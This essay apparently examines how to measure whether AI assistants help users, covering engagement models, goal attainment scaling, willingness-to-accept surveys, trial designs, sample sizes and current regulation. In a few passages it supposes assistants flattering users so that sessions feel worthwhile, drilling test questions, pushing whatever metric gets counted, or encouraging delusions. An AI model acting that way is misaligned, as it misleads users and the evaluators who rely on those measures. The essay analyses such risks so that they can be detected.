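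### Why longer sessions are ambiguous

Companies that infer what users want from how those users behave rely on an assumption economists call revealed preference. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how this assumption can mislead even a company that cares only about its users' welfare. They compare the company to a party host who sees that a guest has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host refills it, but the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it might have been right.

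In their model, a user looks at a series of items, such as posts or videos. Each item is worth v on average while the user still wants more, and looking at it takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, there is a chance q that the user still wants more. Once the user has had enough, there is a chance p each time that impulse carries them on to another item anyway. The expected number of items per visit, T, and the user's expected net benefit, S, are

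T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The parts with q cover the items the user wanted, and the parts with p cover the items that came after. When v = 2 and W = 1, two product changes can have the same effect on usage but opposite effects on the user.

| Version | q | p | Items per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds the user's interest for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
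| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

A developer who sees visits double in length can't tell which change has happened. If p rises any further, a user who foresees the result stops visiting. Usage therefore grows until it drops to zero, and the version with the longest visits gives the user no benefit. Making a product harder to put down can still help users, though. A wittier writing style might both tempt people to stay and increase their enjoyment, in which case adding a little wit helps them but adding a lot does harm.

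Kleinberg and colleagues had social media in mind. An assistant differs because a long session may be spent on one large task. They also treat a user's patient, forward-looking wishes as the real ones. That is reasonable when someone eats more potato chips than they meant to, but less so when someone keeps planning to study in the evening and happily talks about football instead.

### How much use people would rather avoid

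Economists measured this conflict for social media in a 2020 experiment, described in *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026). About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their phone use, and the researchers paid some of them $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of social media, YouTube and web browsers over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. Six weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps for 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that part of their earlier use had been habit.

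Other participants could choose to set daily limits on their own phones, and 89 percent did. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the limits for another three weeks, which suggests that they wanted to use their phones less.

Allcott and colleagues used these results in an economic model and estimate that 31 percent of use came from self-control problems, made worse by habit. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent.

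But people can overuse a product and still be better off with it. The researchers put the cost of overuse at about $20 billion a year across American social media users, while estimates of a single platform's value to its users range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion. The 31 percent figure also doesn't apply to AI assistants, since fixing a spreadsheet is a different activity from scrolling through videos.

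### What each measure captures

| Measure | What it captures | How the score could rise without helping the user | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided test | What someone can do without AI | The assistant drills the test questions | An hour, or weeks to see what lasts |
| Symptom scale | Distress or loneliness, as reported | The developer picks the most favorable of several scales | Usually two weeks or more |
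| Record of behavior | Events such as finished tasks or dinners with friends | The assistant encourages whatever gets counted | Days to months |
| Time use | Where the hours go | Activity moves to a device without a log | Days, or weeks for habits |
| Regret | Whether people wish they had acted differently | A flattering last message makes the session feel worthwhile | A day for wasted time, years for a big decision |
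| Goal attainment | Progress toward what the user set out to do | Users set easy or vague goals | Weeks to months |

Of these measures, tests taken without the chatbot are the hardest to inflate, provided the chatbot's developer doesn't write them. *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026) describes a course on mathematical proofs in which some students got a tutoring chatbot earlier than others. Homework scores rose for the students who had access at the time, but exam scores did not. However, a test measures a user's goal only if the user wants to learn the skill, and most people who ask an assistant to fill in a customs form don't want to learn how to do it themselves.

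Records of behavior need interpretation. More visits to a therapist could mean that an app made people worse or that it persuaded them to get help. Time use is just as ambiguous, because an extra hour at work may reflect a promotion or be a burden.

To measure regret about use, Allcott and colleagues asked people whether they had used their phones too much, too little or the right amount over the past three weeks, and by what percentage they would ideally have changed their use. About 42 percent wanted no change, while about 40 percent would have cut their use by more than a fifth. An assistant's developer could ask the same question in a minute. *Digital Addiction*, the original 2022 article, reports evidence that people are partly unaware of their lack of self-control, so the answers may understate the problem. The question also doesn't measure regret about consequences. Someone may be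 content with the ten minutes they spent asking a chatbot about a quarrel but later regret the message they sent.

### Setting the goals first

Goal attainment scaling comes from a mental health center in Minneapolis. In *Goal Attainment Scaling*, Kiresuk and Sherman (1968) objected to giving every patient the same tests. The center's outpatients ranged in age from 16 to 80 and had very different problems. Clinicians complained that standard tests missed the aims of their therapy. "I'm not trying to cure his Multiphasic!" they said, referring to a personality test.

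Under the new method, staff wrote down goals for each patient before the patient was randomly assigned to a treatment. For each goal, they described possible results on a scale from −2 to +2, where 0 was the most likely result. Later, someone not involved in the treatment scored the actual result.

In a trial of an assistant, users could set their own goals with an interviewer's help. Krasny-Pacini, Hiebel and colleagues (2013) list rules for turning goals into scales in *Goal Attainment Scaling in rehabilitation*. Each scale should cover one kind of change, with roughly equal steps that a stranger could score from observable facts. The goals should matter to the person, and even the top score, +2, should be realistic. Tomás's scales for three months might look like this.

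| Score | Writing in English (weight 3) | Leaving work by six (weight 2) | Seeing friends (weight 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | No usable emails | 0 or 1 day | No dinners |
| −1 (today) | 1 | 2 or 3 days | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 4 or 5 days | 2 |
| +1 | 3 | 6 or 7 days | 3 |
| +2 | 4 or 5 | 8 to 10 days | 4 or more |
| How to check | Five emails written without AI, judged by a colleague | Building records for ten working days | Calendar for the past four weeks |

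After three months with an assistant that writes his emails, Tomás leaves work by six on eight days out of ten and has had two dinners with friends, but he can't write a usable email alone. His scores are −2, +2 and 0.

Kiresuk and Sherman combine such scores into a single number,

T = 50 + 10 × Σwx / √[(1 − ρ)Σw² + ρ(Σw)²],

where x is the score for a goal, w is its weight and ρ is the assumed correlation between goals, usually 0.3. (This T has nothing to do with the length of a visit.) For Tomás, Σwx is −2 and the square root is about 4.54, so T is about 45.6. He began with −1 on every goal, which gives 36.8. The combined score has therefore improved by almost nine points, even though he has gone backward on the goal he cares about most.

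That decline would go unrecorded if evaluators followed Krasny-Pacini and colleagues, who advise placing a patient's starting point at −2, the lowest level, even when the patient could get worse. In rehabilitation, where doctors expect improvement, this leaves more levels for recording progress. An assistant can weaken a user's skill, so its evaluators need at least one level below the starting point. Krasny-Pacini and colleagues also consider medians and rank-based tests more suitable than averages, because a step from −2 to −1 may not equal a step from 0 to +1.

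Easy goals are a smaller problem than badly written scales. If users set their goals before random assignment, the goals will be about equally easy in both groups, although a trial can't detect a benefit if everyone reaches the top score of +2 anyway. According to *Proposed criteria for appraising Goal Attainment Scales used as outcome measures*, the quality of the results depends heavily on who writes the scales.

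An interviewer should help users make their own goals precise instead of replacing them with goals written by an AI. Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized but Unowned*, had 470 people reflect on their past year and then either write three goals or receive three that a language model had drawn from their reflections. The model's goals were much more specific and measurable, but people felt less committed to them. Two weeks later, 46.6 percent of those with AI-written goals had acted on at least two, compared with 72.8 percent of those who had written their own. Part of that gap may arise because it is easier to claim to have acted on a vague goal.

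Satisfaction right after a session can exaggerate how much a chatbot helps users make progress on their goals. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) randomly assigned 517 employed adults to set career goals with an AI coach, after a written questionnaire, or without support. Two weeks later, the 323 people in the analysis rated their own progress. The coach group reported 0.33 SD more progress than the group without support, but only 0.08 SD more than the questionnaire group, which was not a significant difference. Right after the session, however, the coach group had been 0.52 SD more satisfied than the questionnaire group.

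However, people in this trial set their goals after random assignment, and those with the coach had more specific goals, so the groups rated their progress on different kinds of goals. People who felt answerable to the coach may also have rated their progress more generously. Both problems would shrink if users set goals before assignment and someone else scored their progress.

### The price of a month without AI

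Economists often value a free product by asking how much money people would want to give it up, known as their willingness to accept. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) made American adults who use AI one hypothetical offer each, between $1 and $500, to give up all AI tools for a month. They used the share who accepted each amount to estimate the distribution of willingness to accept.

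| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 1,491 | 1,908 |
| Mean price for a month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median price for a month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Estimated value to all US adult users, per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

Half of users would apparently give up AI for a month for less than the price of a lunch, while a minority would want hundreds of dollars. The large totals come from multiplying the mean by the number of users. The mean could be higher, because the calculation caps answers at $500 and 12 percent of respondents refused even that. The median for 2025 is uncertain, since the paper also gives it as $2.27. Respondents didn't actually have to give up AI, unlike the people whom Zhao and colleagues paid to stop.

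A high price may well reflect real benefit. People who use AI for work or technical help asked for more money than others, as they would if it saved them effort. But the strongest predictor of the price people asked was how often they used AI, and habit would also produce that pattern.

*Social media, wasting time, and product traps* (Sunstein, 2026) gives reasons for caution based on social media research. Facebook users would typically pay $5 a month to use it but want $99 a month to stop. People tend to ask more to give something up than they would pay to get it, but the gap is seldom this large. In a 2018 experiment, people gave up Facebook for four weeks. Beforehand, the median price they wanted for a month away was $100. They were happier without it, but afterward they still wanted about $86 to stay off for another month.

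People who ask for money to give up social media are not necessarily making a mistake. Sunstein notes that they may value being informed or keeping in touch with friends even if it makes them slightly more anxious, and well-being questionnaires can miss this. They may also want to avoid being the only one missing out. American college students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for a month, but they would have paid $28 for everyone at their college, themselves included, to leave it together.

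The amount people want for giving up AI could also partly reflect a fear of falling behind others who use it. Suppose a student whose professor grades on a curve wants $100 to give up AI for a month, but only $20 if the whole class does the same. Then $80 of the price is protection against falling behind. The surveys asked people only about giving up AI by themselves, so they can't separate this protection from AI's other benefits. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that any bias probably affected both surveys, which makes the increase between them more informative than either estimate alone. But both habit and the pressure to keep up could have grown as more people used AI, so some of the increase may not be extra benefit.

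### Flourishing metrics and the charge of paternalism

Researchers could measure how well people's lives are going overall instead of asking for a price. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) proposes judging AI systems by six dimensions of well-being: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary. Researchers would combine questionnaires with records such as sickness absence or participation in community groups. They would then compare the change in flourishing with what would have happened otherwise and with the resources spent.

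They recognize that an average can hide a loss. If an assistant improves financial well-being by 0.6 SD and reduces relational well-being by 0.3 SD, the average of six equally weighted dimensions still rises by 0.05 SD. They therefore want minimum thresholds for each dimension and each affected group. In their example, a company's AI system raises output by 15 percent and cuts errors by 12 percent, but workers lose autonomy, security and meaning in their work. The system fails to meet the thresholds until the company redesigns it.

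Ruan and colleagues say that nobody has tested the proposed framework in a field trial and that its weights have no empirical basis yet. A trial of a writing assistant would also be far too small to detect an effect on the planet.

A more basic objection is that a fixed index is paternalistic, because it replaces people's priorities with someone else's. A novelist might use an assistant to finish a book, see friends less for a year and consider the year well spent, but the index would record a loss in relational well-being. Someone with no interest in spiritual life would still get a spiritual score. Kiresuk and Sherman had a similar worry about clinics imposing middle-class values on patients, and wanted patients' stated goals on record so that others could see the conflict with the clinic's values.

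Ruan and colleagues reply in part that the people affected should help set the weights and thresholds, and that people in nearly every culture studied value the human domains of flourishing they build on. But a vote on the weights still overrides the novelist's own priorities. The objection is strongest when a developer trains an assistant to steer people toward a better score on the index, and much weaker when the index is used as a warning. If users become lonelier on average, a developer can ask them whether they knew and whether they accept it, without deciding for them that friends matter more than books.

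Standard measures also detect harms, such as delusions, that users wouldn't think to mention when they write down their goals.

### A few scores instead of one

A trial of a writing assistant like the one Tomás uses could reasonably include an unaided writing test, a measure of whether users met their own goals, the question about ideal use and a loneliness scale. A trial of a therapy app would replace the writing test with a symptom scale. Usage data would still help explain the results, for instance by showing whether people who missed their goals had stopped using the product or had come to rely on it.

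Combining the four measures into one score would make it easy to rank two versions, but developers would have to choose the weights, and so decide for Tomás how many free evenings his English is worth. Separate scores let him see the tradeoff and choose for himself. They are also harder to game, since flattery might make people regret their sessions less but won't help them write an email alone.

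The set of outcomes should be small because each added outcome is another chance of a false positive. Researchers can correct for this with a stricter significance threshold for each outcome, but to keep the same statistical power they then need about 40 percent more participants for four outcomes and about 90 percent more for twenty.

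## Trials that developers could run and regulators could require

Developers already run A/B tests and could easily add a survey about users' lives. Outsiders can measure whatever outcomes they choose, but they can't turn off a feature in a developer's product.

| Design | Question it answers | Who can run it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout | What does a new feature or model do to users over time? | The developer | People without the feature leave or find it elsewhere |
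| Random assignment between versions | Which version is better for users? | The developer, or researchers with their own volunteers | Both versions may be harmful |
| Staggered release | What does getting the tool now do, compared with getting it later? | Schools, employers, governments, developers | The comparison ends when everyone has the tool |
| Encouragement | What does the tool do to people who use it because of a prompt? | Anyone who can contact potential users | The prompt may affect people in other ways |

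### Withholding a feature or comparing two models

Suppose a company gives its assistant a memory of earlier conversations. Some users may get better advice, while others may start to confide in it instead of in friends. The company could leave memory off for a random 1 percent of users (the holdout) for six months, then send a loneliness scale to the holdout and to a random sample of everyone else.

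A company could also withhold every new feature from the same holdout group for a year. That would show the combined effect of the year's changes, which may be noticeable even if the effect of any single change is not.

Some people in the holdout will hear about the memory feature and move to a competitor that has it. If the company surveys only those who stay, it misses the users who wanted memory most, so it needs to email the people who left as well. The result applies only to memory, not to the assistant as a whole.

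Leaving a feature off for some users exposes nobody to a new risk, and the company could have delayed it for everyone. Asking people how lonely they are or looking up their exam results is more intrusive and needs their permission. The company should ask for permission in the same words from users with and without the memory feature, because a request that mentions memory might attract different kinds of people in each group.

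Random assignment between models raises a harder ethical problem. If staff suspect that one version encourages delusions, they shouldn't give it to thousands of people to find out. If their doubts are less serious, an outside board could watch the results and stop the trial early. Users will sometimes switch models by hand, but analysts should still count them in their assigned group.

Comparing each new model only with the one before can hide a slow decline. If five updates each make users 0.04 SD lonelier, each will probably pass its own test, but together they will make users 0.20 SD lonelier. Keeping a small group of users on the first model would reveal the decline, if the company can keep running that model safely.

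### Releasing a tool in random order

A school system that can't give every school an AI tutor at once can draw lots to decide which schools get it first. In a hypothetical example, scores on a test taken without AI help rise by 2 points a term without the tutor, and the tutor adds another 3.

| Schools that get the tutor in | December | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 50 | 55 | 57 |
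| April | 50 | 52 | 57 |
| September | 50 | 52 | 54 |

The schools that start in January gain 5 points by March, but they would have gained 2 of those without the tutor. Comparing them in March with schools that don't have the tutor yet gives the correct effect of 3 points. By October every school has the tutor, so no comparison group is left and the design is poor at measuring effects that take years to appear.

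Schools that already have the tutor can also make a misleading control group, which is a less obvious problem. If the tutor's benefit doubles to 6 points in a school's second term, the January schools reach 60 in June, a gain of 5 points since March. The April schools have also gained 5 points since March, so an analyst who used the January schools as the control group would wrongly conclude that the tutor did nothing. The right comparison is with the September schools, which don't have the tutor yet.

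People who know they will get a tool later may behave differently while they wait, as can happen on a waiting list for therapy. They may also press for early access, as developers did in Microsoft's Copilot experiment.

Releasing a tool to whole schools or offices limits spillover, which happens when one person's access affects someone in the other group. Spillover often makes a tool's effect look smaller, as when students share a tutor's explanations with friends who don't have it. But it can also make a tool seem to help when it has no overall benefit. Suppose 1,000 people compete for 100 job interviews, and a random half of them get an AI assistant to write their applications. If the assisted half win 60 interviews and the others win 40, the assistant seems to raise people's chances from 8 to 12 percent. But if all 1,000 had the assistant, there would still be only 100 interviews, and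 the average chance would stay at 10 percent.

### Prompting people to use a tool

Nobody can keep a random half of a university's students off ChatGPT for a year, but an encouragement design leaves everyone free to use it and prompts only some of them. Suppose a university emails a random half of its students a free subscription and a short lesson on studying with ChatGPT. During the term, 50 percent of the prompted students study with it, compared with 30 percent of the other half. At the end of the term, the prompted students score an average of 0.04 standard deviations higher than the other half on an unaided exam.

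If the prompt helped only by getting more students to use ChatGPT, the whole difference comes from the 20 percent whom it moved to do so:

effect on those students = 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.20 SD.

The division depends on several assumptions:

- The prompt changed exam scores only by getting people to use the tool.
- Nobody used the tool less because of the prompt.
- Students who would have used the tool anyway did not change how they used it.
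- Prompted students did not affect the scores of the others.

The third assumption is doubtful here, because the lesson might also help the 30 percent who would have used ChatGPT anyway. If it raised their scores by 0.05 SD, that would account for 0.015 of the 0.04 SD difference. The effect on the students the lesson persuaded would then be 0.025/0.20, or about 0.13 SD. Google's estimate of 0.38 SD for students who spent at least 12 hours with Gemini relies on a similar division and is probably too high for a similar reason.

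Even if all the assumptions hold, the 0.20 SD estimate applies only to students who used the chatbot because of the email. Students who would have used it anyway may gain more, and those who ignored the email might gain nothing.

### How many people a trial needs

With n people in each group, the standard error of the difference between the groups is √(2/n) SD. For an 80 percent chance of a significant result at the usual 5 percent level, the true effect d has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Setting d = 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives

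n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 15.7/d².

| True difference between the groups | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.30 SD | 175 |
| 0.20 SD | 393 |
| 0.10 SD | 1,570 |
| 0.04 SD | 9,800 |

The encouragement trial needs about 9,800 students per group because it has to detect a difference of only 0.04 SD between everyone prompted and everyone else. If the university could directly assign students to use ChatGPT or not, and the effect was 0.20 SD, it would need 393 per group. The encouragement trial has to be 25 times as large because the prompt changes ChatGPT use for only a fifth of students. Even at that size, its estimate of the effect of using ChatGPT would be imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.34 SD.

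The formula assumes equal groups, a single measurement per person and no dropouts. Measuring people before the trial as well reduces the number of participants needed, and assigning whole classes instead of individuals increases it. If classes have 30 students and classmates resemble each other as much as the Sierra Leone researchers assumed, detecting an effect of 0.10 SD would take about 159 classes in each group.

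Few universities could recruit that many people, but a large developer could. If a company with 100 million users put 1 percent of them in a holdout and only 5 percent of those answered its survey, it would still have 50,000 answers. With as many from other users, it could reliably detect a difference as small as 0.018 SD, compared with about 0.4 SD for a trial with 100 people per group. The company should decide in advance how large an effect would matter, because with so many people even a trivial one will be statistically significant. A large sample also doesn't fix the bias if lonely users are less likely to reply in one group than in the other.

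A holdout can be half the size the formula gives if the company surveys a very large number of users who have the feature, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty then comes from the holdout. For an effect of 0.10 SD, the holdout would need about 785 people.

### What regulators ask for now

| Rule or promise | What it covers | Does it ask for evidence of users' outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| US device law | Chatbots sold to treat or diagnose an illness | Yes, but the evidence expected of generative AI is still unsettled |
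| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Seven companies with companion chatbots | Only for what the companies already know |
| California's Senate Bill 243 | Companion chatbots | No |
| UK device regulations | Software with a medical purpose | Yes, but not necessarily a randomized trial |
| OpenAI's statement on what it optimizes for | ChatGPT | No |

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone furthest in discussing trials. In November 2025 it asked an advisory committee about a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe for major depression. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the committee wanted developers to choose outcomes that suit the condition and the patients, and thought waiting lists may not be ideal control groups. It also noted that nobody may yet understand how engagement with such a device relates to patients'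 symptoms. The committee wanted independent investigators to run long trials of any version that would diagnose and treat people without a doctor.

That was advice, and it didn't cover most of the chatbots people use. The chair said the meeting would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). In *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, Moen (2026) counted 1,614 AI devices on the FDA's list in September 2026 and found that none was a generative AI product for a mental-health condition.

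In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices generally. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes it as a request for early input that sets no expectations about evidence. Under the ideas summarized in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), developers would first test the finished device on benchmarks, then confirm the results with patients' records, trained actors or real cases. This testing "might not require a prospective clinical study in every case". The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterward.

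Earlier trials exposed a weakness in both ideas. In the Oxford trial, exam questions and simulated patients poorly predicted how real people did with the chatbots. Actors might be better predictors, but they also start from a script. The monitoring would consist of repeated benchmarks, clinicians' reviews of sampled replies and checks for declining performance. None of these has a control group, so they could catch a dangerous reply but couldn't show whether patients were recovering faster than they would have anyway. A holdout or a staggered release would add that information.

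The FDA may not make the trade. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that the agency's device center has previously offered to accept data collected after a product's release but has been reluctant to do so in practice. The agency also received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI: Stakeholders offer competing views on FDA's regulatory approach*.

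In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, sent orders to seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the maker of Character.AI. The companies must explain how they test and monitor their companion chatbots for harm, especially to children, and how they make money from engagement. These orders can uncover unpublished trials, but they don't require companies to run any.

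California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for responding to suicidal messages and to remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That count is hard to interpret because it could rise if users are more distressed, if the chatbot gets better at detecting distress, or if more people use it.

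In the United Kingdom, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a purpose such as treating or diagnosing disease. Under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, the maker then needs a clinical evaluation, which can draw on published studies of similar products. An app for general well-being may fall outside these rules, and so may a general-purpose chatbot that people use for the same problems.

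*Generic AI or Nothing* shows why that boundary matters. It reports a survey of 393 recent users of a purpose-built AI well-being app, conducted after the app left the UK market in January 2026. Of those surveyed, 27 percent now relied mainly on general-purpose AI, 26 percent had no support, and 13 percent had moved to professional care. Sixty percent said their access to support had worsened.

The survey suggests that applying strict rules only to therapy apps will send some users to products for which nobody has to provide evidence. It doesn't show that the app had helped its users or that losing it harmed them. If the company had closed accounts in random order over two months, it could have compared people who still had the app with people who had just lost it.

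Developers' promises not to maximize the time people spend with chatbots also don't require them to check how those people are doing. OpenAI, for example, says it cares more about whether people got what they came for than about how long they stayed.

### OpenAI's advice to governments

OpenAI gives governments stricter advice in *Responsible AI in Education*, a November 2026 report on its work with education systems in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. According to Park's (2026) Korean-language summary, *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서*, OpenAI writes that account activation, usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning. It recommends independent evaluations that suppliers cannot veto.

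The report contains no measurements of learning yet. Of 828 Estonian teachers who answered a survey, 794 used AI in their work, and 723 estimated how much time it saved them, with an average of 1.8 hours a week. Such estimates can be wrong, as they were for METR's programmers, who were confident that AI had saved them time. Estonian students rated their learning app only 3.07 out of 5, but by OpenAI's standard this doesn't show that they learned nothing from it.

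Evidence on how chatbot use affects learning may come from a randomized trial in Estonia, which is part of a national program. Apolitical, a network for public servants, reports that Estonia planned the evaluation from the start and is not trying to increase use of the app for its own sake. Chat logs alone would not be enough. OpenAI analyzed a large sample of homework conversations in *Learning Never Stops* (2026) but acknowledges that it can't yet tell how many were productive practice and how many were a search for quick answers.

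Schools elsewhere mostly buy AI tools without such evidence. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found strong causal evidence in only 20 of more than 800 papers. EdReports, a nonprofit that reviews teaching materials, looked at 10 companies that had added AI to their materials and found that only one had outside evidence that the AI improved results (Apfel, *Study: EdTech Is Rushing AI Integration Before Proving It Works*, 2026). A later review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues concludes that AI tools can improve students' experience of learning without improving what they learn, so student satisfaction can't replace evidence of learning.

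### What a credible requirement would contain

A regulator could require developers to register each trial publicly before it starts, including the main outcome, length, number of participants and planned analysis. It should also set a minimum precision. Otherwise, a company that has to show its chatbot does no harm could run a trial with 50 people per group and report no significant harm. The confidence interval would extend almost 0.4 SD either side of the estimate, so the trial could easily miss serious harm. It would be better to require the company to rule out any harm larger than a fixed limit. If the limit is 0.10 SD and the chatbot has no effect, a trial needs about 1,570 people per group for an 80 percent chance of passing. Rare harms such as suicide attempts would need to be counted separately, among far more people.

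People who don't work for the developer should do the analysis, with access to the raw data. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes a similar pilot for safety, in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine the alignment of OpenAI's models and the company's safeguards and monitoring. The pilot's protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The same arrangement could work for users' outcomes, which the pilot doesn't cover.

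However, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. If a regulator set the terms of access, a developer couldn't narrow them later.

Developers would also have to publish results that show no benefit. Suppose a tutor raises scores by 0.05 SD and many schools each test it with 175 students per group. About one trial in 15 will show a statistically significant gain, and the estimated gain in each of those will be at least 0.21 SD. If only these trials are published, schools will expect at least four times the real benefit.

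Finally, developers have to test again when the model changes. Apfel describes vendors adding AI to school products without telling the schools, which makes earlier quality checks unreliable. The FDA's discussion paper raises the case of a company whose device runs on someone else's model, which the supplier may update at any time. Since not every update needs a six-month trial, a regulator could require a short comparison for each major model and a long holdout that runs in the background. A change in how the chatbot interacts with people, such as a warmer personality or added memory, should count as major even if benchmark scores stay the same.

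### Cost, delay and obsolete models

Large developers can afford these trials. Zhao's team offered each participant $22.25 for completing surveys. At that rate, surveying 3,140 people would cost about $70,000, plus staff and software, and the encouragement trial would cost about $440,000 in survey payments. A start-up with a few thousand users could be unable to find enough participants, and Innolitics warns that studies required before release can bankrupt companies. A regulator could exempt small products that make no medical claims, or fund shared trials in which several small companies test their tutors against the same control group. An exemption would be harder to justify for an app that treats severe depression, since its users face the same risk however small the company is.

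Delay is a more serious objection when a product works. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that a framework that is too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. For most assistants, a trial need not delay the release. With a 1 percent holdout, 99 percent of users get the feature on the first day, and a staggered release can follow a schedule the company would have needed anyway. Most users are then exposed before anyone knows the result, which is acceptable for a writing aid but much less so for a chatbot that treats suicidal patients. Chatbots of that kind should still be tested in a trial before release.

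The objection that trial results become obsolete is partly right. Innolitics points out that a study before release captures one version of a model months before launch, and by the time a year-long trial ends, the developer may have replaced the model twice. A trial could instead randomize access to the service rather than to a fixed model, so that participants get each update as it comes. It would then measure the effects of using the product for a year, which is closer to what a school or parent wants to know, although it couldn't identify which update caused them.

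Some findings also hold for later models. People who practiced with GPT-5 did slightly worse without it, as students had with GPT-4 two years earlier. According to Stanford SCALE's *OpenAI launches Learning Lab to build evidence base for AI in education*, OpenAI plans to combine long causal studies with shorter ones that give earlier signals, in a research network meant to continue across model releases. The short studies will be useful only if their early measures predict the later ones. Researchers can check that by following the participants of a few short trials for a full year, even if the model they used is no longer available.
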